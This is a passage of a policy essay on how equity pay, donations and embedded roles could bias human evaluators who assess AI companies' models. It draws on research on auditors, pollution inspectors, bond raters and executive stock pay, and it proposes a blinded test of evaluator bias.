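The agency can also stop a company from selling a new drug by withholding approval, a power that no levy can provide. Members of the US Congress have proposed giving government a comparable power over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that three major proposals would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

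If those evaluators were federal employees, existing law would cover conflicts that AEF-1's checklist misses. It is generally a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances, their spouse's, or those of a company they are negotiating a job with. By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not have required evaluators to hold a license. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, the bill it was based on.

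Few government agencies can pay evaluators the $550,000 a year that an AI company may offer a mid-level researcher. A government may also want its country's companies to win an international race, or may be a large customer of the models its staff are testing. Public pay makes an evaluator independent of the company, but she still depends on the politicians who set her agency's budget.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on government support for embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. The company probably knows more than most legislators about what evaluators need, but it would be helping to write the rules for its own inspection.

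### Charities that depend on AI shares

Donations can free an evaluator from relying on fees, but much of the money available for AI safety comes from people who own AI companies. METR used to accept some of it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a forum post that METR was open to gifts from individual AI company employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct.

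A rule against taking AI companies' money is expensive for an overseer to follow. Barnes wrote that METR's ability to recruit depended partly on its fundraising, because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. Staff at those companies have since become some of the richest potential donors in the field.

The rule may also be hard to apply to indirect gifts. Several pooled funds support METR, and their managers decide where the money goes. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund and its managers independently chose METR, the employee arguably would not have directed the gift. METR could ask these funds to keep such money separate, but it might still know roughly where a fund's money came from.

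Gyges describes another indirect route, through Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving financed a program at the research organization RAND, which then gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes there is no proof. An investor's influence over a grant probably weakens with each step. But if most of the field's money ultimately comes from AI shares, an evaluator could have good reason not to offend AI investors as a group, even if no single investor could threaten its budget.

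Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund could make this problem much larger. Mowshowitz notes that Dario Amodei lists the company's contribution of 5% of its stock among the costly things it has done for safety. At the $83 offer price, the fund's shares were worth about $70 billion. If the fund spent 0.1% of that on outside evaluators each year, they would receive $70 million, seven times the RAND grant. Evaluators who came to rely on that money would have a strong reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

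The simplest protection would be to bar the fund from supporting anyone who evaluates Anthropic, but that could leave good evaluators short of money. The fund could instead sell some shares and make a single cash gift to a pool that assigns evaluators across the industry. A fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't shrink the pool, and if Anthropic had no say in how the pool spent the money, the company would have no later payment to withhold.

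### What outsiders know and how long they can stay

As critics of outside oversight point out, outsiders know less than the staff they are checking. For its November assessment, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself. Six embedded evaluators can't follow the work of more than 5,000 employees, so they will still depend on insiders to tell them where to look.

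Embedding evaluators in a company gives them more information, but it can also make them more like insiders. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would limit such ties, although they would lose some of the knowledge that made them useful with each move.

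Another remedy is to let outsiders check the evaluators' reasoning. In the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators were competent and tough, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Outside scientists also have less to gain than company staff from faster development. This works only to the extent that companies allow the evidence to be published. Anthropic's redactions in November left readers relying on METR's judgment.

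Amodei's promise that evaluators may publish what access they were refused helps a little, because a company that hid something would look suspicious. But Anthropic could still end the arrangement altogether. A law could bar a company that expelled its evaluators from releasing new models until it let them back in.

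## Does a financial stake bias honest judgment?

An evaluator who keeps quiet about a fault to protect her shares is at least slightly corrupt, and a large enough reward or penalty could persuade her to report it. But her shares might also affect whether she sees a fault at all. She could repeat a test after a bad result but not after a good one, or accept the most comfortable explanation for a model's odd behavior, and then sincerely report that the model is safe. The threat of losing deferred pay would do little to prevent this, because she doesn't think she is being lax.

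Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, called this process moral seduction. To explain a series of American accounting scandals, they argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If the same is true of AI evaluators, giving them shares isn't safe, even if they are honest.

### Auditors and agents who take a side

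*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes a first experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases in which a company had stretched accounting rules that gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who were told they worked for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor.

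Corruption can't easily explain this difference, because the cases were hypothetical and nobody gained anything by approving the accounts. The auditors also had reason to watch for bias, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. But judging by the published statistics, the true gap could plausibly be anything from less than one percentage point to about 15.

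To test whether money was responsible, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same description of a fictional company. The agents advised their clients on its price, then gave the experimenter a private estimate of its value. A panel of accounting and finance professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate came within $3 million of that figure, so biasing it could only reduce their earnings.

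On average, the sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. People who know they are biased may therefore correct for it far too little.

How the agents were paid made no detectable difference to their private estimates. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if the price favored their client, and some hoped the client would reward them afterward with up to $10 of further business. In another experiment with 112 new participants, every agent received a fixed $9, and the sellers' agents still privately valued the company at $16.5 million, while the buyers' agents valued it at $11.3 million. Spending a few minutes getting to know the client had no significant effect either.

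These null results weaken the case for cash pay, but they are not decisive. The pay experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Every agent also had a client to serve, and money may add little to an existing loyalty. An AI company's employees have a similar loyalty to their employer, even if it pays them entirely in cash. The risk of bias is probably greatest for staff who write the company's public argument that a model is safe and must then judge privately whether that argument is right.

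The agents may have wanted their private estimates to match the advice they had just given. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility but expect working professionals to feel the same pressure, perhaps more strongly.

### Learning the incentive first

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) tested how a commission affects advisers who otherwise have no stake in their recommendation. Across several experiments, they asked more than 9,000 people to recommend one of two products, each a gamble, to a client. Product A had a 60% chance of paying $2. Product B had either an 80% or a 40% chance, and the adviser didn't know which. Each adviser saw the result of one random draw from B and learned which product would earn them a 15-cent commission.

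A draw that pays $2 raises the probability that B is the better product from 50% to 67%, so an honest adviser should recommend B. If her commission is for A, she has a conflict of interest. In the first experiment, 213 advisers faced such a conflict. Of those who learned about the commission before seeing the draw, 79% recommended the product that earned them a commission, compared with 62% of those who saw the draw first. Both groups had the same information when they gave their advice, so the 17-percentage-point difference came from the order alone. When the draw and the commission favored the same product, the order made no significant difference. Gneezy and colleagues had found a similar effect of order in *Bribing the Self* (2020).

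Among advisers who had looked at the evidence without knowing their incentive, 62% still took the commission, which is as informative as the difference between the groups. Many of them presumably knew what they were doing. The effect of learning the incentive first looks more like self-deception. When the researchers paid advisers for accurate guesses about B's quality, the advisers gave less weight to draws that conflicted with their commission than to draws that supported it.

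Some people also choose conditions that make self-deception easier. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia charged advisers a third of their commission to learn about it before seeing the draw, 41% paid. When they charged for seeing the draw first, 30% paid. When the choice was free, 45% of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law preferred to learn about the commission first. Advisers who behaved more selfishly in a separate task were more likely to have this preference. If safety staff could choose whether to give up their equity, those who did would therefore probably be the people who least needed to.

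An AI evaluator who owns shares in her employer learns her incentive long before she sees any test results. The company can't reverse that order unless it hides whose model she is judging. Selling her shares may not fully solve the problem either. According to a University of Oxford (2016) summary of another experiment, *Persistent bias in advice-giving*, commissions might continue to bias advisers' recommendations after they are abolished. An evaluator who came to trust a company's models while she owned its shares might still trust them after she sold the shares.

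Independent confirmation of the order effect would be useful. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) registered a laboratory replication due to end in February 2027. The advisers in the study will play several rounds, which should show whether the effect fades with experience.

### Whether disclosure helps

An easier remedy is to let evaluators keep their shares but disclose them publicly. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. AEF-1, the standard for AI evaluators, also relies on it.

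Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, however. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally discounted a biased adviser's advice too little, even when they knew about the bias. Advisers, meanwhile, could exaggerate more after disclosing it, both because they expected listeners to discount their advice and because they felt that having given fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, tested both explanations and again found that disclosure can lead to more biased advice.

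Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of causing serious harm but reports 8% because she owns shares in its developer. Readers who don't know about the shares believe 8%. If she discloses them and reports 6%, and readers add one percentage point to correct for her bias, they believe 7%. Their estimate is then further from hers than it was without the disclosure.

Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that feedback, sanctions and professional norms seem to reduce the harm in some other experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. When an evaluator sincerely believes her own lenient verdict, readers have no such clue, and nobody, including her, knows how large a correction to make.

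Competition between advisers could also keep them honest. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports an experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect told clients about the value of jars of coins. It concludes that mandatory disclosure can worsen a conflict of interest and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But competition encourages honesty only if clients want the truth, as people guessing the value of a jar do. A company choosing an evaluator for its own model may prefer a lenient one.

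Disclosing a financial stake is more useful to someone who can act on it than to a reader who can only guess how much to discount the evaluator's judgment. A manager who learns that an evaluator owns shares can give the job to someone else.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field experiment on paying auditors was run in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting factories there must submit a yearly report from an auditor they hire and pay. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work.

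Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the third-party audit system was largely corrupt. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

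The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within about two weeks.
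- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

Auditors reported that 93% of smoke and dust readings from the old-system plants' boilers were within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors put 73% of their readings in a narrow range just under the limit, where only 19% of the engineers' readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old-system audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying with the law. The reforms reduced such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied,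 so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting more honest auditors.

Auditors whose numbers cluster just below a legal limit are inventing data, not deceiving themselves. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that better incentives can reduce fraud, but little evidence about evaluators who believe their own reports.

The effect on pollution was smaller and less certain. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner wastewater, but part of that drop came from a few plants in the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. Honest reports seem to have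 changed plants' conduct only where someone was likely to act on them, so reports from AI evaluators who can publish but can't stop a release may not change what developers do.

The researchers couldn't measure the separate effect of paying auditors from a pool because they introduced most of the reforms together. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped, since reported pollution jumped at the reformed plants when it began, but the researchers hadn't randomized its timing. They argue that the reforms depended on one another. Without random assignment, plants could still have looked for a lenient auditor, and without repeat readings, they could have undermined the higher fee with bribes. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. A company that pays its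 evaluators in cash but never checks their work would adopt only some of the reforms that worked in Gujarat.

### Bond raters who changed customers and owners

Rating a bond is more like evaluating an AI model than measuring smoke is, because it requires a judgment about the future that may take years to test. In July 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had begun charging issuers in 1970. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

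While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase reduced an issuer's borrowing cost by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved it $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

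This is good evidence that a new paying customer can shift professional judgments, because a general change in bond quality would have affected both agencies' ratings. It doesn't show whether individual analysts knew they were being generous. Because the fees went to the agency, the study is more relevant to evaluation firms with corporate clients than to employees with shares.

The change in Moody's ratings after 2000 bears more directly on equity. In October 2000, Dun & Bradstreet spun off Moody's as a separate listed company, partly to give senior executives Moody's shares and options. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012) compares Moody's ratings of new corporate bonds with S&P's ratings of the same bonds. From 1995 to 1999, Moody's was stricter than S&P by an average of 0.30 of a notch, the smallest step on the rating scale. From 2001 to 2005,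 it was more lenient by an average of 0.29. S&P's own standards showed no change. The shift at Moody's was larger for big issuers and for bonds close to a higher rating. Fees alone can't explain the shift, because Moody's had already been charging issuers for three decades.

Moody's became more lenient even though a rating agency depends on its reputation. Defenders of share ownership might have predicted the opposite. Kedia and colleagues mention two scholars who argued that lawyers at a listed firm would have no incentive to let profit distort their judgment, especially if the firm paid them in stock, because its share price would reflect its reputation.

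This study was a preliminary draft, and a stock market listing changes much more than pay. Former Moody's employees told a government inquiry that the company's culture had shifted toward revenue and market share. Executives with new shares may have put pressure on analysts whose own stakes were small. A more generous rating is also not necessarily wrong, since Moody's might have been too strict before. But the pattern of who benefited looks more like Moody's was trying to win business than correcting its ratings.

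Even within one company, evaluators may judge more accurately when they are further from the business. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied a rating agency's assessments of collateralized debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans or bonds. The agency's surveillance team was more accurate than its ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. This supports separating evaluators from product teams, however they are paid.

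### How far the evidence applies to AI evaluators

AI evaluators work under several of the conditions that produced bias in these studies. A model's behavior during a test often has no single correct interpretation, as in the accounting cases. Outside evaluators usually want the client to hire them again, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A lenient verdict on a model, like a generous bond rating, may not be proved wrong for years.

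The amounts of money are not comparable. An adviser who bends the truth for 15 cents might refuse to do it for $120,000 if the decision affected people's lives, or might find the larger sum harder to resist. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia found no simple relationship between the size of the commission and how many advisers wanted to see it first. When they cut the commission to one cent, only 13% of advisers paid to see it first, but doubling it to 30 cents did not raise demand by a similar amount.

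A very large stake could even be easier to guard against, because everyone can see it. Moore and colleagues suggest that people recognize money as a motive more readily than loyalty, which might be why the agents in their study let their roles, but not their pay, affect their private judgments. But noticing a bias isn't enough to remove it. The agents knew their roles had influenced them, yet they underestimated the effect and corrected too little. They also faced no punishment for a false report, whereas an AI evaluator might lose her reputation for one.

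The repeat readings in Gujarat would also be hard to copy in full in AI oversight. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure its smoke again. A second evaluator can similarly rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, but she can't measure how the model will behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet. Repeat checks should therefore work best on measurable abilities. For judgments that depend on interpretation, it may be more practical to hide from evaluators whose model they are judging.

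### A test with real evaluators

Researchers could test for bias among AI evaluators fairly cheaply. They could collect risk reports and test results for older models from several companies, then ask people to score how dangerous each model seemed and say whether they would have released it. Each person would see the developer's name on some reports but not on others. The raters would include AI company employees with shares, employees of the same companies without shares, and outsiders.

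Simply comparing people with and without shares would be misleading, because the two groups may also differ in knowledge, temperament and confidence in the company. Comparing judgments made with and without the company's name on the report helps to separate these influences. If a shareholder is more lenient toward a report when she knows it comes from her own company, greater knowledge of AI can't be the reason.

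| Who becomes more lenient on seeing their employer's name | Likely explanation | Remedy it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with shares, but not those without | The shares bias judgment | Cash pay |
| Both groups, equally | Loyalty or trust in colleagues matters more | Outside evaluators |
| Neither group | Any unnoticed bias is small | Protection for people who report faults |

The test couldn't detect deliberate silence, since nobody would lose anything by scoring an old model honestly. It would also need about 115 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap in approvals as large as the one between 29% and 21%, assuming each rater judged five reports and the variation matched that among the accounting firm's auditors. METR's whole staff would fill less than a third of one group, so most of the raters would have to come from the companies. Some would recognize their own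 company's model from its writing style. The researchers could ask every rater to guess the developer of the unnamed model in each report, then separately analyze the ratings where the guess was correct.

Employees without shares may differ from those with shares in other ways, so a company could assign pay at random. It would recruit new evaluators willing to accept either shares or cash of equal value, randomly choose which each received, and compare how the two groups scored the same named and unnamed reports a year later. If the reports covered older models, the company could also check the scores for accuracy, because users and outside testers have had time to find faults that the original evaluators missed.

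## What shares and deferred pay did to executives' conduct

Hardly anyone has studied how AI evaluators respond to their pay, but for decades economists have studied executives who own shares in their companies. American listed companies must publish their top executives' shareholdings, so researchers can compare executives with large and small stakes and check which of them misstated profits, overpaid for acquisitions or caused a bank to fail. A chief executive who decides whether to release a model also oversees AI, so this research applies fairly directly to people like Anthropic's founders. It is weaker evidence about evaluators, who can report on a model but don't run the company.

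### Large stakes and false accounts

False accounts resemble misleading safety reports in that someone inside the company knows, or ought to know, about a problem that would lower the share price if it came out. If owning shares tempts people to hide bad news, companies whose chief executives' wealth depends most on the share price should misstate their accounts more often.

*The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting* (Burns and Kedia, 2006) found that the more a chief executive's options gained from a rise in the share price, the more likely the company was to misreport. It found no such link for shares, restricted stock, long-term incentive payouts, salary or bonuses. One likely reason is that an option can't be worth less than zero, so an executive whose deception comes to light has less to lose than one who holds the same number of shares. But the finding is a correlation,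 and companies that grant many options may also be growing fast or have weak boards, either of which could lead to bad accounts.

Later studies also linked misreporting to options but differed on which kind. *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?* (Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson, 2007) found misstatements far more likely when the chief executive had very large holdings of in-the-money options, which are already worth exercising. *CEOs on the Edge* (Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, 2008) found manipulation more likely when chief executives had more out-of-the-money options, which are not worth exercising at the current price, and when they owned fewer shares. According to INFORMS, the society that published their study, Harris and Bromiley found that misrepresentation became much more likely when options made up a high percentage of the chief executive's pay. Companies doing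 extremely badly for their industry were also more likely to misreport.

Options could be dangerous whether the share price is above or below their exercise price. An executive whose options are in the money has large gains to protect, while one whose options are worthless at the current price has little to lose from a gamble. Anthropic's staff mostly have in-the-money options, since their average exercise price is far below the share price. A recruit whose options were priced at the close of the first day of trading would have had out-of-the-money options a day later, after the price fell. Chief executives who owned more shares manipulated earnings less, which supports the case for paying executives in equity.

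By contrast, Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, found no consistent link between fraud and executives' equity, which they measured in several ways. They compared companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of accounting fraud between 1996 and 2003 with two groups of companies it had not accused. Compliance Week's *link between executive comp and accounting fraud* describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same study. That version covered 50 frauds and found that fraud became more likely as stock made up more of executives' pay. If it was the same study, the team's result changed as the work went on, which is a reason not to put much weight on any single result from so few frauds.

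### Why the accounting studies disagree

*Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker, 2010) reviewed ten earlier studies. Eight found some positive link between equity and misreporting, but the link was to different parts of executives' pay, including unvested options, vested shares and the whole portfolio. The two that found no link used similar measures and overlapping samples.

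Armstrong and colleagues blamed much of the confusion on how researchers chose comparison companies. Most researchers matched each company that had misreported with one of similar size in the same industry that had not. They then used a statistical formula to adjust for remaining differences, such as debt or the makeup of the board. If the formula is wrong, the adjustment can create a false link between pay and misreporting or hide a real one. Many samples were also small, with between 50 and 200 companies, and came from a database of the largest American firms.

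Armstrong and colleagues instead started with pay, ranking several thousand chief executives a year by how much each would gain from a 1% rise in the share price and dividing them into five bands. They then formed 4,559 pairs of companies for the years 2001 to 2005. The companies in each pair were similar in size, debt, growth prospects, governance and other respects, but their chief executives were in different bands.

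Before the companies were paired, larger stakes went with more shareholder lawsuits and SEC accusations, but after pairing that link disappeared and in some comparisons reversed. Among pairs one band apart, the companies with larger stakes had 119 manipulation-related restatements the following year, compared with 153 at those with smaller stakes. In the comparison between the top two bands, the SEC had accused 9 companies in the highest band and 29 in the one below it.

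This is the best evidence in the accounting literature that owning shares need not make people dishonest, but it is fragile. In one comparison, companies in the highest band had 31 restatements and the companies paired with them had 55. That difference would stop being convincing if some unmeasured trait, such as the chief executive's taste for risk, made one company in a pair about 1.4 times as likely as the other to have the smaller stake. Only about 5% of the pairs were three or more bands apart, and 72% were just one band apart, so the study mostly compares large stakes with slightly larger ones and can't show what would happen if someone with a fortune in shares had none.

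The period studied also matters. When Armstrong and colleagues applied their method to the earlier SEC cases that Erickson and colleagues had studied, the largest stakes were associated with more accusations, although unmeasured differences between the companies could easily explain that result too. Between the two periods, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts in response to the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Shares may tempt executives to misreport mainly when they expect to get away with it. If so, the earlier period is probably the better guide to AI, because outsiders check a company's safety reports much less thoroughly than auditors now check its accounts.

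All these studies count only misreporting that somebody caught. If executives with large stakes hide it better, the studies will make them look more honest than they are.

### Shares that are about to vest

The date an executive can sell equity may matter more than the total amount they hold. In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) calculated how much stock and how many options were due to vest for American chief executives each month. Boards had usually set these dates years earlier, so a chief executive's current prospects are unlikely to explain why a lot of equity vests in a particular month. The timing of vesting is therefore a cleaner test of how pay affects conduct than the size of a stake.

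Chief executives tend to sell much of their equity once it vests, so they benefit if the share price is high that month. Edmans and colleagues studied share buybacks and acquisitions from 2006 to 2015, both of which can raise the price. They compared months in which the amount of vesting equity differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of a fairly large difference.

| After one standard deviation more vesting equity | Share buybacks | Acquisitions |
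|---|---|---|
| Usual chance in a month | 24.5% | 5.7% |
| Increase in that chance, in percentage points | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in share return in the first year, in percentage points | −0.44 | −0.25 |
| Change in the second year | −0.44 | −0.24 |

The chief executives also concentrated their own share sales shortly after announcing buybacks. Companies often buy back shares because they think the shares are cheap, but chief executives who believed that would have had little reason to sell their own at the same time. Vesting also predicted later write-downs of acquired businesses, which suggests that some chief executives had overpaid for them.

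For example, executives at the software company Bazaarvoice wrote to one another that buying its main competitor, PowerReviews, would leave them with no real competitors. Bazaarvoice bought PowerReviews in June 2012. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. In January 2013 the US Department of Justice sued to undo the deal on competition grounds, and the price later fell below $7. Even if the executives suspected that the government would object, they could sell their shares before it did.

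The average effects are small, and other things can affect a company's returns in the years after an acquisition. But the people who lost out were shareholders who kept their shares, and equity is supposed to align executives' interests with theirs. The public has even less protection from an executive who plans to sell soon.

Vesting equity may also reduce investment. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found slower growth in research and capital spending when more of an executive's equity was vesting. The decline equaled 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Some of the canceled projects may have been wasteful, so this result alone doesn't prove that the executives harmed their companies. Edmans and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that chief executives shift news toward the months when their equity vests. An AI company's managers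 could do the same by announcing a new model just before a date when they can sell shares and publishing an awkward test result just after it.

The expiry of a lock-up resembles vesting in that the date is known in advance and people can then sell shares they have held for years. Anthropic's next such date is December 15. But a lock-up's expiry releases many people's shares at once. Colleagues whose shares vest in different months from the chief executive's may still object to a rushed decision when the chief executive's equity vests. With a lock-up, the chief executive, the safety team and the engineers may all want a high price in the same week.

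An evaluator who sold her shares gradually would care much less about the share price on any single date. Suppose she has $3 million in shares and a bad report would lower the price by 4% for two weeks. If she had planned to sell everything in those two weeks, the report would cost her $120,000. If she sold equal amounts every week for 50 weeks, it would cost her $4,800. A company could set such a schedule for its evaluators and forbid them to change it. Gradual sales wouldn't help if the report lowered the price permanently, because she would then lose money on every share she had yet to sell.

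Edmans and colleagues suggest barring chief executives from selling shares for a short time after a buyback. The equivalent in AI would be to ban sales after each major release for long enough that outside users can find the worst faults. Staff at a company that releases a new model every few months might then never be free to sell, so the ban would probably have to cover only the people who approved the release, and only some of their shares.

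### Bank chiefs before the 2008 crisis

Defenders of equity pay expect executives who own large stakes to avoid risks that could ruin the company. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, tested this belief by comparing the stakes that 95 American bank chiefs held at the end of 2006 with their banks' results over the next two years, during the financial crisis. The median chief executive's shares and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay, which should have encouraged caution.

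Banks whose chief executives had more to gain from a rise in the share price did worse in the crisis. An increase of one standard deviation in that stake was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. Larger cash bonuses and greater exposure to options were not associated with worse results. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that poor alignment between chief executives' and shareholders' interests couldn't explain the crisis. In their view, chief executives with large stakes probably took risks that they sincerely but mistakenly expected to benefit shareholders.

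The bank chiefs' losses suggest that they did not see the crash coming, since they would otherwise have sold their shares. They lost about $31 million on their shares on average, although the median loss was closer to $5 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales of shares they had owned at the end of 2006.

The study shares a weakness with any comparison of stakes measured in dollars. A bank that profited from risky mortgages before 2006 would have had a higher share price, which would have made its chief executive's shares worth more. The risky strategy could therefore have produced the large stake, rather than the stake leading to the strategy. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for the banks' size and recent share returns, which only partly deals with this problem. When they measured each chief executive's stake as a percentage of the bank's shares instead of in dollars, the link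 with share returns was weak or absent.

Even so, nothing in their results suggests that large stakes made bank chiefs run their banks more safely. Dario Amodei's shares, valued at the offer price, were worth more than a thousand times his reported 2025 pay. If a stake worth eight years' pay didn't make bankers examine their mortgage bonds closely enough, a bigger one may not make an AI company's founder examine a model more closely.

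In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) disputed the idea that executives who lost so much couldn't have had bad incentives. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers, both failed investment banks, had taken out since 2000. The figures come from company filings and are in January 2009 dollars.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
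|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings in early 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Cash from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total cash from bonuses and sales | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

The chief executives of the two banks had each lost more than $900 million on paper since their banks' share prices peaked in early 2007. But both executive teams had already taken out much more cash than their holdings were worth at the start. Neither company took back any bonuses after the profits behind them vanished. Shareholders who had held their shares since 2000 lost most of their money.

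The facts in both studies can be true, although Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treated the studies as support for rival explanations of the crisis. Suppose a risky strategy earns an executive an extra $10 million a year in bonuses and share sales, but carries a 10% chance each year of a collapse that would wipe out her $60 million in unsold shares. On average, she gains about $4 million a year. The gamble is in her interest when she takes it, even if the bank later collapses and she regrets not selling her shares.

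Bebchuk and colleagues show that an executive's losses when a bank collapses are a poor measure of the incentives the executive had before then. They don't claim to have shown that pay caused the two failures, and they accept that the executives didn't foresee the collapse and would have made far more without it. Their evidence comes from ten people at two banks famous for failing, with no comparison to banks that survived.

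Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have likewise cashed out billions of dollars before anyone could know how their models would turn out. The proposal to let evaluators sell their shares early would free them from worrying about the share price when they judge the next model, but it would also let them keep the gains from models they have already approved, even if those models turn out badly. Letting them sell but holding back part of the cash could guard against both problems.

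Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked at the four highest-paid executives below each chief executive and found no detectable connection between their stakes and how the banks fared. The sample is too small to rule one out, but the result would fit the idea that a stake does the most damage when the person who makes the final decision holds it. This is another reason to include the chief executive in any policy of cash pay.

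### Pensions, clawbacks and compulsory delay

Supporters of deferred pay hope that executives will become more cautious if the company owes them money, and investors seem to expect this. In 2007, new rules made American companies disclose how much they owed their chief executives in pensions and other deferred pay. Wei and Yermack (2010), in *Deferred Compensation, Risk, and Company Value*, measured how share and bond prices changed at 244 non-financial companies when investors first saw these figures. The median chief executive was owed $5.2 million.

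Wei and Yermack compared each chief executive's mix of debt and equity with the company's own mix. A chief executive who is owed $5 million by the company and has $10 million in its equity has a debt-to-equity ratio of 0.5. If the company has borrowed $2 billion and its shares are worth $10 billion, its ratio is 0.2, so the chief executive has relatively more to lose from a bankruptcy than its investors do. About 29% of the chief executives had a higher ratio than their company.

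At such companies, the higher the chief executive's ratio was relative to the company's, the more bond prices rose and share prices fell over two days. Both bonds and shares also became less volatile. Investors apparently expected these chief executives to take fewer risks, which suits lenders but deprives shareholders of possible gains. Shareholders lost more than lenders gained, so the companies were worth less overall.

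That loss is not necessarily an argument against deferred pay for AI executives, because Wei and Yermack count only investors' money, not any benefit to the public when a company takes fewer risks.

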